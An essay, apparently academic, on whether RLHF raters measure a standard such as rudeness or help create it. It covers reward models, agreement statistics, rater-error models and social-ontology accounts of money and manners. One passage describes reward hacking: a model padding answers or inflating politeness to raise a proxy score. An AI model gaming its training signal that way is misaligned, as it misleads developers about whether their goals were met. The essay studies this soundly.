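# When human raters set the standard instead of measuring it in AI alignment

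## How human ratings are used in training, and two things a rating can do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots, on people's judgments of what the models write. Developers turned to it because some of what they want from a chatbot is hard to define in code. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether software passes its tests, but it is much less clear how one could check whether a reply is rude, a joke offends, or an answer reveals private information. So developers hire raters, people who judge text or model outputs for training or testing, and train the models on their judgments.

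The method leaves open whether a rater who calls a reply rude is reporting a fact about the reply that would hold whatever the rater thought, or whether human judgment, the rater's or somebody else's, is part of what makes it rude. The answer affects what a disagreement between raters means, what a rater can get wrong, and whether a model that has learned to please raters has cheated.

### From verdicts to a trained model

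RLHF is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers teach the model to follow instructions, tune it to human preferences, and train it on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF is the main method for tuning to preferences, which Lambert says is largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Politeness probably belongs in this second kind of training.

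*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which distinguishes three roles a rater can have, breaks the method into four steps. First, raters compare outputs. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors ranked the responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. They also answered yes-or-no questions about single responses, such as whether one denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. As Lambert points out, a response can be preferred to the alternatives shown and still be bad, since all of them may be wrong.

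Next the developer combines the verdicts. When several raters have judged the same item, the developer can keep either the majority's answer or the proportion of raters who said yes.

The third step is to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts human verdicts and gives any response a score. Most reward models are based on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves every probability the same.

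Finally, the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Raters take no part in this step, which Ouyang and colleagues ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, and many developers now get some of their verdicts from another AI model. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI verdicts in the latest models is unknown. When an AI model gives the verdict, one can still ask whether the human judgments it approximates set the standard or measure it.

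Accounts of the reward model tend to use the language of measurement. Lambert writes that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes each item has a latent strength, which people's preferences reflect with some noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) likewise describes the aim as inferring a latent reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, however, calls the reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". The formula fits the raters' choices equally well whether its scores track something that existed before they chose or merely summarise how they chose. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says that developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", and gives the example of judging which of two tones is kinder. If there is no right answer to that question, it is hard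 to see what the latent strength could be, apart from the raters' tendency to choose one tone over the other.

The same assumption is built into the ordinary definition of reward hacking, which is scoring well on the training signal without achieving what developers meant the signal to stand for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "true, unobserved objective" from the proxy used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes a model towards outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true objective. For example, if raters tend to prefer longer answers, the model learns to pad its answers instead of improving them. The paper also lists "politeness inflation" among the typical patterns. The word "inflation" implies that a reply has some right amount of politeness, apart from the amount that scores well.

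Developers can use the raters' own judgments to correct a reward model that has mispredicted them, but it is harder to know what standard to use when the raters approve of a bad result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it. Such a test shows that the model fits the raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what the developers care about.

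### Agreement beyond chance

Developers often check a panel, the raters hired for a particular set of items, by measuring how often its members agree. Raw agreement overstates their consistency because raters would sometimes agree even if they were guessing, so developers usually correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

Suppose two raters sort 100 replies into rude and not rude, and give the same verdict on 70. If each of them calls half the replies rude, chance alone would bring them together on about 50. Kappa is the agreement they reached above chance, divided by the most they could have reached above chance:

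(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Two raters who both call nearly every reply polite will often agree by chance, so the same 70 matches would give a lower kappa.

Real panels can produce figures close to these made-up ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked raters which of two summaries was better. The raters agreed about 73 per cent of the time, where a random rater would have reached 50. When the researchers compared summaries themselves, they agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest pairs, about 80 per cent of the easiest, and about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them notice which summary was better, or it may have let them decide what "better"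 would mean. It probably did some of both. Either would raise kappa, so we can't tell from a high kappa which happened.

### A thermometer and a vote

To measure something is to report, rightly or wrongly, a fact that does not depend on the report. A thermometer reading is a measurement because the room has a temperature before anyone looks, and the reading can be wrong about it. To constitute something is to make it the case by judging or accepting it to be so. An election works this way, since there is no winner for voters to identify before they vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins because people voted that way.

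An exit poll is a measurement, like a thermometer reading, even though it measures votes. The pollster's figure can be wrong, and it doesn't decide who wins. Similarly, human judgment can determine a fact that a rater only reports. This matters whenever the raters are not the people whose attitudes determine the fact.

Plato raised the same contrast in the *Euthyphro*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but disagree about why. Socrates holds that the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro holds that the acts are pious because the gods love them. Checking which acts are pious and which the gods love could not settle the disagreement, since both men expect them to be the same acts.

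The same question arises about people's judgments as about the gods'. If a reply is rude exactly when attentive, well-informed people would judge it rude, they might judge it so because it is rude, or it might be rude because they would judge it so. (The philosopher Crispin Wright devised a formal test for telling these apart.) If rudeness works as Socrates thought piety did, getting it right is an achievement, since even good judges working in good conditions could have got it wrong, whereas on Euthyphro's view such judges could not have got it wrong, because their judgment is what makes the reply rude.

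Whether a reply is rude depends on the words, the speaker and what came before, and hardly anyone would say that people's judgments alone make it rude. Judgments partly constitute rudeness if those other facts don't fully determine whether the reply is rude and people's judgments determine the rest. In that case, the same words in the same situation would not have been rude if the relevant people had judged them differently. "Partly" can also describe one person's contribution, as when a single vote helps elect a candidate without deciding the election.

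Constituting something is also different from causing it. A thermostat's reading can cause a room to warm by switching on the heating, but the reading doesn't constitute the room's warmth.

### Human-made datasets and the facts in them

Researchers use the term "ground truth" for the labels that they treat as correct when they train or score a model, and people make these labels. Jaton (2024), in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, drew on 30 months as a scholar and technician inside AI teams to argue that ground-truth datasets are shaped by the teams that make them. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) extends the claim to every ground truth, including those that come from instruments. But it doesn't follow that labellers decide what is true on every subject, about craters as much as about manners, and the examples in *Position* help to show why.

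One example is a catalogue of new impact craters on Mars, which labels a crater as fresh only if there are images of the spot from both before and after the impact. Högberg and colleagues observe that the catalogue therefore probably labels some fresh craters as not fresh. This observation makes sense only if a crater's age is independent of its label. Another example is a widely used mushroom dataset whose compiler labelled species of unknown edibility as poisonous, which had no effect on whether those species are poisonous.

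The terrain example is less simple. Researchers sorted the Martian surface into 14 types, and the model they trained reached 74 per cent accuracy. They then sorted the same pixels into five broader types, and a new model reached 92 per cent. People decide what the labels distinguish, and there may be no single right set of types. But once they have chosen the types, a labeller can still put a patch of ground in the wrong one.

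Högberg and colleagues would probably resist this distinction. They prefer "constructing sense" to "making sense" of data, because the second phrase suggests a ground truth that exists before anyone labels it. They answer the objection that datasets represent natural facts by saying that different choices would have produced a different ground truth. This is correct if "ground truth" means the dataset those choices produce, which is roughly how they define it, but the craters would be the same whatever choices were made. They also point to doctors who disagree about the same medical images. This disagreement is good evidence that doctors are imperfect instruments, but not that their opinions make a tumour malignant.

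We can't tell whether rudeness depends on human judgment just from the fact that people made the dataset. People compile records of craters, which exist regardless of what anyone thinks, and of election results, which depend on how people voted. Deciding which of these rudeness more closely resembles requires an argument about rudeness itself.

### Six raters against four

Suppose a chatbot replies to a user, "As I said, the answer is no." Ten raters judge whether the reply is rude, and six say it is.

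If the developer uses the majority verdict, the reply enters the training data as rude and the four other verdicts are lost. If the developer keeps proportions, it enters as 0.6. Neither label shows whether the four raters missed something, the six saw something that wasn't there, or nobody made a mistake.

On one view, whether the reply is rude doesn't depend on what the ten raters think, so either the six or the four have misread it. On another, a community's shared attitudes set the standard, and the raters report those attitudes well or badly. On a third view, the standard is set by whoever has the job of deciding, which could be the panel through its combined verdict or the developer through its instructions. On a fourth, each rater has their own standard, and all ten are correct by their own standards.

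## The view that raters measure a standard independent of them

On this view, at least four of the ten raters who judged "As I said, the answer is no" are mistaken. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes the underlying assumption that labels uncover "some single, latent parameter in the data", a quantity that nobody observes directly and that disagreement obscures.

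Developers who assume that raters measure an independent standard can deal with disagreement by taking the majority's label, having the raters discuss it, bringing in another rater to break the tie, or leaving out the item as too hard. Kraus and Kroll think the assumption suits tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document, but not tasks such as identifying sexist language. Other researchers defend it for sexist language too.

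### A true value and three sources of error

The simplest version of the view treats a rating like a reading from a ruler. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write a measurement of someone's height as the true height plus an error. If the ruler isn't biased, the errors cancel out over many readings and the average approaches the true height. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply the idea to labels and split the error into three parts:

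label = true value + item difficulty + rater tendency + passing circumstances

Item difficulty covers anything about an item that causes raters to make mistakes. One of their examples is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves it unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. Rater tendency covers traits that a rater has across all items, such as strictness, or a lack of medical knowledge that leads the rater to reject the same true claim about vitamin D every time. Passing circumstances, such as tiredness and distraction, can lead a rater to correctly accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and then reject the same claim in a later session.

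Suppose a reply has a true rudeness of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The rudeness is easy to miss, which takes a point off everyone's rating. A strict rater adds a point and loses half a point to distraction, and so gives the reply 4.5. (For yes-or-no labels, Chew and colleagues add up the terms on a hidden scale and convert the total into the probability that the rater gives the correct label.)

Averaging over many raters and sessions will remove the effects of strictness and distraction, provided they push ratings up as much as down. It won't restore the point that everyone misses, so the average will settle at 4 however many raters the developer hires. The ratings would look the same if the true value were 4 and nobody had missed anything. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar example from dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more. Averaging the heights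 in those profiles wouldn't recover the true ones. Using a tape measure would, but it isn't obvious what could provide a similar independent measurement of rudeness.

Chew and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their model. They used a dataset in which four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, and later judged whether each label and its explanation made sense. The researchers needed a true label for each pair, so they took the one that the raters had endorsed most often. The odds that a rater would depart from this label were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. That is partly built in, because the researchers counted an item as ambiguous when the raters had endorsed more than one label for it. More importantly, an "error" in this test was a departure from what the group endorsed, so the test could not have caught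 a mistake that the group shared. (The researchers also fitted a version in which each rater has their own truth, and thought it described these data better.)

### Estimating the truth and the raters together

A developer usually knows neither the true labels nor how accurate each rater is. Knowing the labels would make it easy to work out each rater's accuracy, and knowing that accuracy would make it easy to weigh the raters' verdicts and estimate the labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate both together. The paper was written with medical records in mind, where doctors make errors in recording a patient's answers and the "true" answer may not be available.

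The method starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the share of raters who called each reply rude. Treating that guess as correct, it estimates how often each rater says "rude" when a reply is rude and how often when it isn't. It keeps these rates separate because a rater can be good at spotting rudeness and also prone to false alarms. It also estimates the share of all replies that are rude. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each reply is rude, giving more weight to more accurate raters, and uses the new probabilities to update the estimates. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

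To see how the weighting works, suppose three raters judge a reply that has an even chance of being rude before anyone looks at it. The first rater is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are each right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not a reply is rude. The first says "rude" and the others say "not rude".

If the reply is rude, the first rater is right and the others are wrong: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

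If it is not rude, the first rater is wrong and the others are right: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability that the reply is rude is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8, so the one rater who called it rude outweighs the other two. The two would have exactly balanced the first if each had been right 75 per cent of the time.

We can learn these accuracies without an answer key from how often each pair of raters agrees. If rude and polite replies are equally common, the first rater will agree with each of the others on 58 per cent of replies, while the other two will agree with each other on only 52 per cent. Accuracies of 0.9 for the first rater and 0.6 for each of the others would produce those figures.

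Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would fit the verdicts equally well. All three raters would then usually be wrong, and the probability that our reply is rude would be 0.2. Someone has to choose between the two solutions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the method on verdicts from AI models, picks the solution that agrees better with the majority. This is normally sensible, but it assumes that the majority is usually right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that if too many raters always give the wrong answer, the method "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

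Shared mistakes are probably a more realistic worry than perverse raters. The method assumes that, given the true label, raters make errors independently of one another. Suppose instead that the two weaker raters always make the same mistakes. They will agree with each other every time and, as before, with the first rater 58 per cent of the time. The method will then estimate their accuracy at 100 per cent and the first rater's at 58 per cent, even though the first rater is the most accurate of the three.

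Passonneau and Carpenter still make a good case for the method over simple agreement scores, since two raters who both always give the wrong answer agree perfectly. They used it to label the sense in which a sentence used a word, with up to 25 raters per sentence. It gave most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly. But that certainty is the model's estimate and depends on its assumptions about error. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) relaxes one of these by letting items differ in difficulty. The method also assumes that items fall into distinct classes. If rudeness comes in degrees, the analysis in *AGORA* (2026) implies that the method settles on the class model that best approximates the ratings, and that more data won't make that model correct.

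The method's most important assumption is that raters can be more or less accurate about something independent of them. Without it, there is no reason to let the first rater outweigh the other two. Like the Bradley–Terry formula, the method can't show that this assumption is true. If three people judged which songs are good, it would still give each of them an "accuracy", even if the number only described how much their tastes agreed. Han and colleagues call what their model infers "consensus categories", a term that fits both an independent standard and agreement among raters.

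### Wrong panels and wrong societies

The best argument for an independent standard is that it allows for everyone on a panel to be wrong. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. After much work, the researchers got their raters to agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. The raters seem to have agreed on a mistake, which would have been impossible if their agreement determined how violent a programme was.

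This example doesn't require a standard that is independent of everybody, though. Kraus and Kroll object that few viewers would share the classification, so the standard the panel missed could be the public's understanding of violence. A stronger case for independence comes from societies that seem to have been wrong as a whole. Many people once saw nothing wrong with remarks about women that their descendants call sexist. If the remarks were sexist all along, nearly everyone at the time misjudged them, and a representative panel from that society would have too. Someone who thinks the society's judgments set the standard seems forced to say that the remarks were fine then and became sexist later, which is hard to believe.

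A defender of community standards might answer that we are judging the past by our own standard, and that our confidence doesn't show that this standard is independent of any community. I think this answer has some force for manners, since few people would say that another century got table etiquette wrong. It has less force for racism and sexism, because racist and sexist remarks harmed the people they demeaned whether or not their neighbours noticed.

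### Hate speech and offence

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat argue in *Subjective Isms?* (2024) that hate speech has a true label. They observe that raters often disagree about what is hate speech, which has led many researchers to conclude that it must be subjective. They think these researchers have confused whether a statement is hateful with whether it offends.

They argue that offence depends on the individual. An American is more likely than a European to be offended by someone burning the US flag, and neither is making an error. Hate speech depends on whether a statement contains a prejudice or stereotype about a group. Stereotypes are collective. Researchers can catalogue a culture's gender stereotypes, and people can recognise a stereotype they don't believe. So for hate speech, unlike offence, there is "a ground truth given by the cultural and temporal context".

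If Cercas Curry and colleagues are right, a rater who takes no offence at "women need to be protected" can still be wrong to label it as not sexist. They suggest that a rater may miss such cases because the stereotype sounds like a compliment, because the rater agrees with it and does not want to think of their own opinion as sexist, or because the rater lacks the experience needed to recognise it. They cite a 2021 study by Larimore and colleagues as finding white raters far less competent than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. They therefore recommend labelling offence and hate separately, asking raters whether a statement refers to a stereotype about a group, and recruiting raters with relevant experience. A majority without that experience should not automatically outvote a minority who have it.

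The distinction seems right to me, and it would remove some disagreement that comes from raters answering different questions. But the evidence about competence can't establish that there is a true label. Two groups' labels can show that the groups differ, but to call one group less competent, we need a reason to think the other group's labels are closer to the truth. For racism we have reasons, such as greater familiarity with the stereotypes and their effects, but they come from outside the labels.

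It is also unclear how independent this truth is meant to be. It doesn't depend on the individual rater or the panel, but it does depend on society in some way. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that what counts as an "ism", their term for racism, sexism and the like, is "liable to change with society", which can be understood in two ways.

The first is that society's shared beliefs create the stereotypes, and a statement is sexist if it relies on one. If a society believed that women are naturally more nurturing than men, the idea would be sexist even if no one there called it that. Whether it is sexist would depend partly on what people believe about women but not on whether they judge it sexist, so the whole society could be wrong about it.

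The second idea is that society also decides where the line falls. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that identifying "the borders of acceptability" requires continuing negotiation with the communities concerned. If that negotiation sets the border, a community can change its mind about a borderline remark, but it is hard to see how its earlier view could have been wrong. The paper contains both ideas, but only the first preserves the full argument from error.

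According to Coyne, raters can give evidence about facts that hold whatever anyone believes, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or about standards made up of a community's beliefs and values. He puts offensiveness in the second group, whereas Cercas Curry and colleagues treat it as individual. In both of Coyne's cases, raters are still measuring something, as an exit poll measures votes.

### What the true value of politeness could be

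The definition of hate speech mentions something other than people's verdicts, but the definition of politeness may not. If someone claims that a reply is truly a 5 for politeness although attentive people consistently give it a 3, we can fairly ask what makes it a 5. No instrument can measure the reply's politeness, and if nobody can say what the true value is apart from people's judgments, perhaps there isn't one.

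Social scientists can reply that they often measure things they can't observe. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Researchers infer it from income, wealth, education and occupation, and they can still get it wrong. For example, an artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than income alone would suggest. Something measured this way is called an unobservable theoretical construct. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) includes the toxicity of language among its examples, and politeness could be another.

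Researchers test whether a measure captures its construct by checking what they call construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, and it is fairly easy to see how they would apply to a politeness score:

- **Face validity:** the scores look plausible, so that a warm apology comes out above an insult.
- **Content validity:** the score covers everything relevant to politeness, including tone and context as well as words like "please".
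- **Convergent validity:** it correlates with other measures of politeness that researchers have already validated.
- **Discriminant validity:** it doesn't mostly track something else, such as length or formality.
- **Predictive validity:** it predicts related things that went into neither the score nor its design, such as whether the recipient writes back.
- **Hypothesis validity:** it supports well-founded hypotheses, perhaps that people are more polite when they ask a stranger for a large favour.
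- **Consequential validity:** using it has acceptable effects, and doesn't, say, penalise people for their dialect.

Jacobs and Wallach's list doesn't include agreement between raters. They do ask for reliability, but they mean that a measure gives stable results when what it measures hasn't changed. They describe a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, more likely because the model was faulty than because his teaching had changed so much. They also warn that agreement between two measures means little if both have the same flaw. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to AI models that judge text, whose scores raise the same problem.

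This is a good answer to the claim that what we can't observe directly can't have a true value. A panel's politeness ratings could fail several of these tests, which would be evidence that the panel had got politeness wrong. But this answer doesn't show that politeness is independent of human judgment altogether. Much of the evidence in such tests would be other people's reactions, such as whether recipients felt slighted or answered coldly. A panel that failed the tests might be disagreeing with the people whose attitudes make a reply polite, rather than missing a fact that those people could also get wrong.

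Measuring a construct is also harder when people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that there are several, sometimes conflicting, theories of what it is. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. A tool like this can't satisfy both conceptions of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute is about values and that better measurement won't settle it.

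They think one can still measure a contested construct after stating which understanding of it one means. The same would apply to politeness if some people understood it as deference and others as friendliness. A brisk, first-name reply might score low on deference and high on friendliness, and raters could be right or wrong about each score. Somebody would still have to decide which of the two to use in training a chatbot, however accurate the raters were.

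## The view that a community sets the standard and raters report it

On this view, a community sets the standard and raters report it, as an exit poll reports a vote. The constituting community for politeness is the people whose shared attitudes make a reply rude or polite, if anyone's do. A panel that gets politeness wrong may simply have misjudged those people's attitudes.

It takes some explaining how attitudes could make anything the case. Philosophers have mostly worked out the explanation on money.

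### Money and collective acceptance

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the American philosopher John Searle contrasts a twenty-euro note with his pocket knife. The knife works because of its physical structure, while the note works only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. Searle gives the general rule as "X counts as Y in context C". For dollars, X is a bill from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, Y is money, and C is the United States. People can accept the rule without liking it. Someone who would rather go back to gold still accepts paper money, in this sense, by taking it as payment.

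Such rules build on one another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and a promise of the right sort counts as entering a contract. No one has to state a rule beforehand. In Searle's example, a group makes Sally its boss merely by putting off decisions until she arrives. He also thinks that when the Russian revolutionaries wanted everyone to say "comrade" instead of using the old forms of address, they were trying to change people's statuses, which the old words helped to keep in place.

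A rule of manners might be that interrupting a speaker (X) counts as rude (Y) at a formal dinner (C). The context matters because the same interruption may be a sign of warmth among cousins.

### What a group cannot get wrong

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, drew a surprising conclusion from a refined version of Searle's account. If a group's acceptance helps to make something money, there are truths about money that the group can't get wrong. Her argument, applied to dollars, goes like this:

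1. Something is money if and only if the group accepts some set of conditions as sufficient for being money, and the thing meets those conditions.
2. Suppose the group accepts that coming from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing is sufficient.
3. Any bill from the Bureau then meets conditions that the group accepts, so by step 1 it is money.
4. This is true of every such bill, so coming from the Bureau really is sufficient, just as the group accepted.

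The argument depends almost entirely on Step 1, and nothing like it is true of animals. People who treated whales as fish were mistaken, because accepting something as a fish doesn't make it one, whereas a society that treats cowry shells as money is not making a mistake. Step 1 also rules out a group being completely ignorant of what money is, because the group can have money only if it already accepts some condition for being money.

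The protection from error covers only the conditions that a group accepts as sufficient. A group may still be wrong to think that only governments can create money, or that God, rather than its own acceptance, made someone king. People can also misclassify single items. A good forgery is not money even if every shop in the country takes it, because it never met the accepted condition. The protection also lasts only as long as the acceptance does, so cowries stop being money if a society switches to gold.

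Thomasson's last restriction matters most for raters. She protects only a group's collective acceptance from error, and a group can accept something without every member accepting it. An individual member can therefore be wrong about the group's rules. Outsiders can be wrong about all of them and have to discover them by investigation, much as they would facts about whales. If a community's collective acceptance determines what is rude, as it determines what is money, a rater from that community can be wrong about rudeness, and a rater from elsewhere is more fallible. A panel of raters has no special authority just because it is a group, since it is usually not the group whose acceptance sets the standard.

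### Three challenges

Even some social facts don't satisfy step 1. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, sorts them by two tests, whether a kind can exist without anyone having thoughts about it and whether a particular instance can exist without anyone recognising it. A recession passes both, since an economy can be in one before anybody has the concept. Khalidi thinks money and war pass only the second. Money wouldn't exist unless people had the idea of it, but a ten-dollar bill that falls unnoticed through the floorboards at the printing works is still a ten-dollar bill. Being a permanent resident of a country passes neither, because officials must have the category and place the person in it.

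In Khalidi's examples, everyone in a community can be wrong about what an event is. In one, a border skirmish drags on and escalates into a war, although no one at the time thinks of it as one. He also discusses Searle's example of a Paris cocktail party that gets so out of hand that it kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz. Searle says it would still be a cocktail party if people thought it was. Khalidi replies that everyone could be mistaken, because whether an event is a war or a party depends partly on what happens and not only on what people call it.

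He groups racism with recessions, and he credits Thomasson with the same view. A society can be racist without having the concept of racism, as long as its members have the relevant prejudices. This fits the better of the two readings of the hate speech argument, on which a whole society can fail to notice its own sexism. So the community view shouldn't cover everything that raters label. It is more plausible for politeness, because nobody can be rude until people have some idea of how they ought to treat each other. Even then, a reply that nobody ever read could be rude, just as the lost bill is still money.

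The philosopher Francesco Guala goes further and rejects step 1 even for money. He calls Thomasson's conclusion "infallibilism" and argues that people can be wrong about their own social kinds. On his account, something is money because of how it functions in exchange, and people's beliefs about what qualifies may not match what functions that way. A currency would stop working as money if every shop began to refuse it, even if everyone still accepted the official definition. Cigarettes can work as money in a prison whose inmates would say that only banknotes are money. The economist Carl Menger had already offered an account of this sort, in which traders accept a good because they expect to be able to pass it on. As Tieffenbach points out, Menger's account gives no role to the shared "we" that Searle thinks imposes a status.

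Guala's point applies well to manners. People may sincerely endorse the rules in an etiquette book, yet take no offence when someone breaks them and be offended by a tone of voice that the rules don't cover. They would then be wrong about their own practice when they state the conditions for rudeness. Thomasson can accommodate some of this, because she allows that acceptance may consist in how people treat things, even if they couldn't state a principle. On that reading, the community can be wrong in what it says about rudeness but not in what it consistently treats as rude. A developer who wants to learn the standard would do better to show raters actual replies than to ask them for a definition.

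*Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) objects that accounts like Searle's and Thomasson's leave no room for borderline cases. If a community's attitudes fix what belongs to a social kind, the community has infallible access to what belongs to it, and nothing could be unclear. Yet much in social life is unclear. For example, the Bank of England leaves shares in money market funds out of its measure of the money supply, while the European Central Bank includes them. The paper argues that requiring this access only of experts doesn't solve the problem, because experts disagree about money too. It concludes that we should give up the idea that attitudes fix the boundaries of social kinds, and think of those kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together.

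This argument would be a serious problem for the community view if it worked, since rudeness has many borderline cases, but it attributes more to Thomasson than she claims. She says that a group can't be wrong that the conditions it accepts are sufficient, but she doesn't say that the group always knows what meets them. A community could be right that needlessly curt replies are rude and still have no settled answer on whether "As I said, the answer is no" is needlessly curt. Brännmark (2024), in *Three sources of social indeterminacy*, expects such cases, because if ordinary people's ideas are disorganised, what they bring about will probably be messy too. The community view survives the objection, but its defenders should accept that for some replies there is no fact for raters to report.

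### Norms that nobody founded

Politeness has no founding act like the law or decree that often establishes money. No one decided that people should say thank you, and few people could list the conditions that make a reply rude. Searle's story about Sally shows that his account doesn't require a founding act, but it still requires people to treat something as having a status, which is a little strained as a description of a brusque tone.

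An account built on expectations fits better. Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that if everyone on Earth but you died, a chair would still be there but social norms would be gone, because they consisted of beliefs that people had about one another. Social norms usually grow out of long interaction and have no identifiable starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* likewise treats the interesting ones as those that emerge "without planning or design".

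For Bicchieri, a rule is a social norm in a group when enough people prefer to follow it, provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed and may punish those who don't, if only with a cold look or gossip. People need not have accepted a definition, and they may follow the rule even if they dislike it. Bicchieri reports that people's behaviour tracks what they think their group approves of much more reliably than what they personally approve of.

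She distinguishes norms from conventions, and manners seem to include both. Her example of a convention is how strangers greet each other, whether by bowing, shaking hands or pressing their palms together. Any of these works if everyone uses the same one. Someone who gets it wrong looks uncouth but does the others almost no harm. Breaking a norm makes things worse for other people, which is why they punish it. Putting the fork on the wrong side breaks a convention, while snapping at someone who asked a civil question is closer to breaking a norm, because it hurts the person who asked.

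Bicchieri's test for telling social norms from moral ones also helps show where the community view applies. "Everyone does it" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm, but not for harming people without cause, because we don't think the duty not to harm them depends on what others do. "Everyone in this office talks like that" partly excuses rudeness, but does much less to excuse a racist joke. Offensiveness probably involves both kinds of norm, since a swear word, unlike a racist insult, may offend only because people expect others not to use it.

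On this account, a reply is rude when it breaks a norm that people in the community expect one another to follow in that situation. The standard can therefore change gradually as expectations change, and it can differ between groups. It also isn't the sum of everyone's private opinions. People can be wrong about what others think, so a norm could survive even if most people privately saw no point in it.

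The account doesn't fully cover chatbots. According to Bicchieri, we learn norms through repeated dealings in situations that we come to see as typical. People have often dealt with curt waiters and officials, and they may carry those expectations over to software. Or they may not mind curtness from something that has no feelings about them to express. If a community hasn't yet formed expectations about a kind of reply, its raters have no standard to report, but they will still give ratings.

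### Raters as evidence about a community

Coyne counts offensiveness among community standards and considers what this means for hiring and questioning raters. He thinks raters can provide evidence of such standards in two ways. They can be typical members, whose reactions together reflect the community's, or good judges of what the community thinks.

If they are typical members, the developer is conducting a survey, and the usual problems of surveys apply. Suppose that 60 per cent of a community finds "As I said, the answer is no" rude, and the developer picks five members at random. A majority of the five will call the reply not rude if no more than two of them find it rude. The probabilities of none, one and two add up to:

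0.4⁵ + (5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴) + (10 × 0.6² × 0.4³) = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317

So the panel will contradict the community about 32 per cent of the time. With 101 raters, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. When a panel contradicts the community, the developer has drawn an unlucky sample. No rater has made a mistake, since each has honestly reported a reaction.

By the same arithmetic, we learn little from the ten raters who split six to four. If the community were evenly divided, six or more of ten raters would call the reply rude about 38 per cent of the time. Even if only 40 per cent of the community found it rude, this would happen about 17 per cent of the time.

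A larger panel helps only if the pool it is drawn from represents the community. If 60 per cent of the community finds the reply rude, but only 40 per cent of the people who sign up for rating work do, five raters from this pool will return the wrong majority about 68 per cent of the time, and 101 raters about 98 per cent of the time. Coyne warns developers who want community standards not to drop raters for disagreeing with the developer, because this makes the panel less like the community.

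He also advises against judging such a panel by how well its members agree. Two people picked at random from our community would agree about the reply only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), however carefully they read it. Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy, as Dawid and Skene's method does, would make matters worse, because it could give less weight to people in the 40 per cent, who report their reactions as accurately as anyone else.

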